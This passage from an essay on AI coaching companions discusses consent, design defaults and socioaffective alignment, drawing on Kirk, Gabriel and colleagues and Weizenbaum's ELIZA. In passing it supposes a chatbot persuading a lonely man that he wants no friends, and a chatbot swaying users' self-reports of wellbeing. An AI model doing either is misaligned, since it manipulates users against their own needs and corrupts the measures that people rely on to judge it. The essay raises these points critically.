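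Making the coach the default would reach more people but weaken the claim that they had chosen it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even when the mode is optional, and they want developers to have these design choices audited. The woman also cannot consent on behalf of her sister, who bears some of the consequences. The proposal would address this with separate constraints on harm to other people.

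A person who chooses freely at first may choose less freely after a long relationship with an AI. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, observe that conventional training treats a person's goals as stable and independent of the system, and argue that neither is true in such a relationship. By "socioaffective alignment" they mean how well a system behaves within the social and psychological world that it and its user create together. They expect these relationships to feel deeper as assistants remember more about each user and do more for her. After a year, the woman might accept her coach's criticism either because the criticism is right or because she does not want to disappoint the coach.

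Knowing how the coach works may not protect her. Kirk and colleagues recall that Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, had a secretary who had watched him write the program for months. After a few exchanges with it, she still asked him to leave the room.

Kirk and colleagues suggest judging these relationships by whether they support basic psychological needs, which psychologists commonly list as autonomy, competence and close relationships. This standard is harder to manipulate than satisfaction. If people need company, a chatbot that persuades a lonely man that he doesn't want friends has not met his need. These needs are also general enough that people with very different ideas of a good life can share them. But they can conflict, as when a finished apology brings the woman closer to her sister but leaves her less able to write the next one. Researchers also measure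 them largely by asking people how capable or close to others they feel, and a chatbot can influence the answers. A developer could reduce this risk by asking the woman to renew or cancel her choice of a coach after a few weeks without it, once she has had time to talk to other people.
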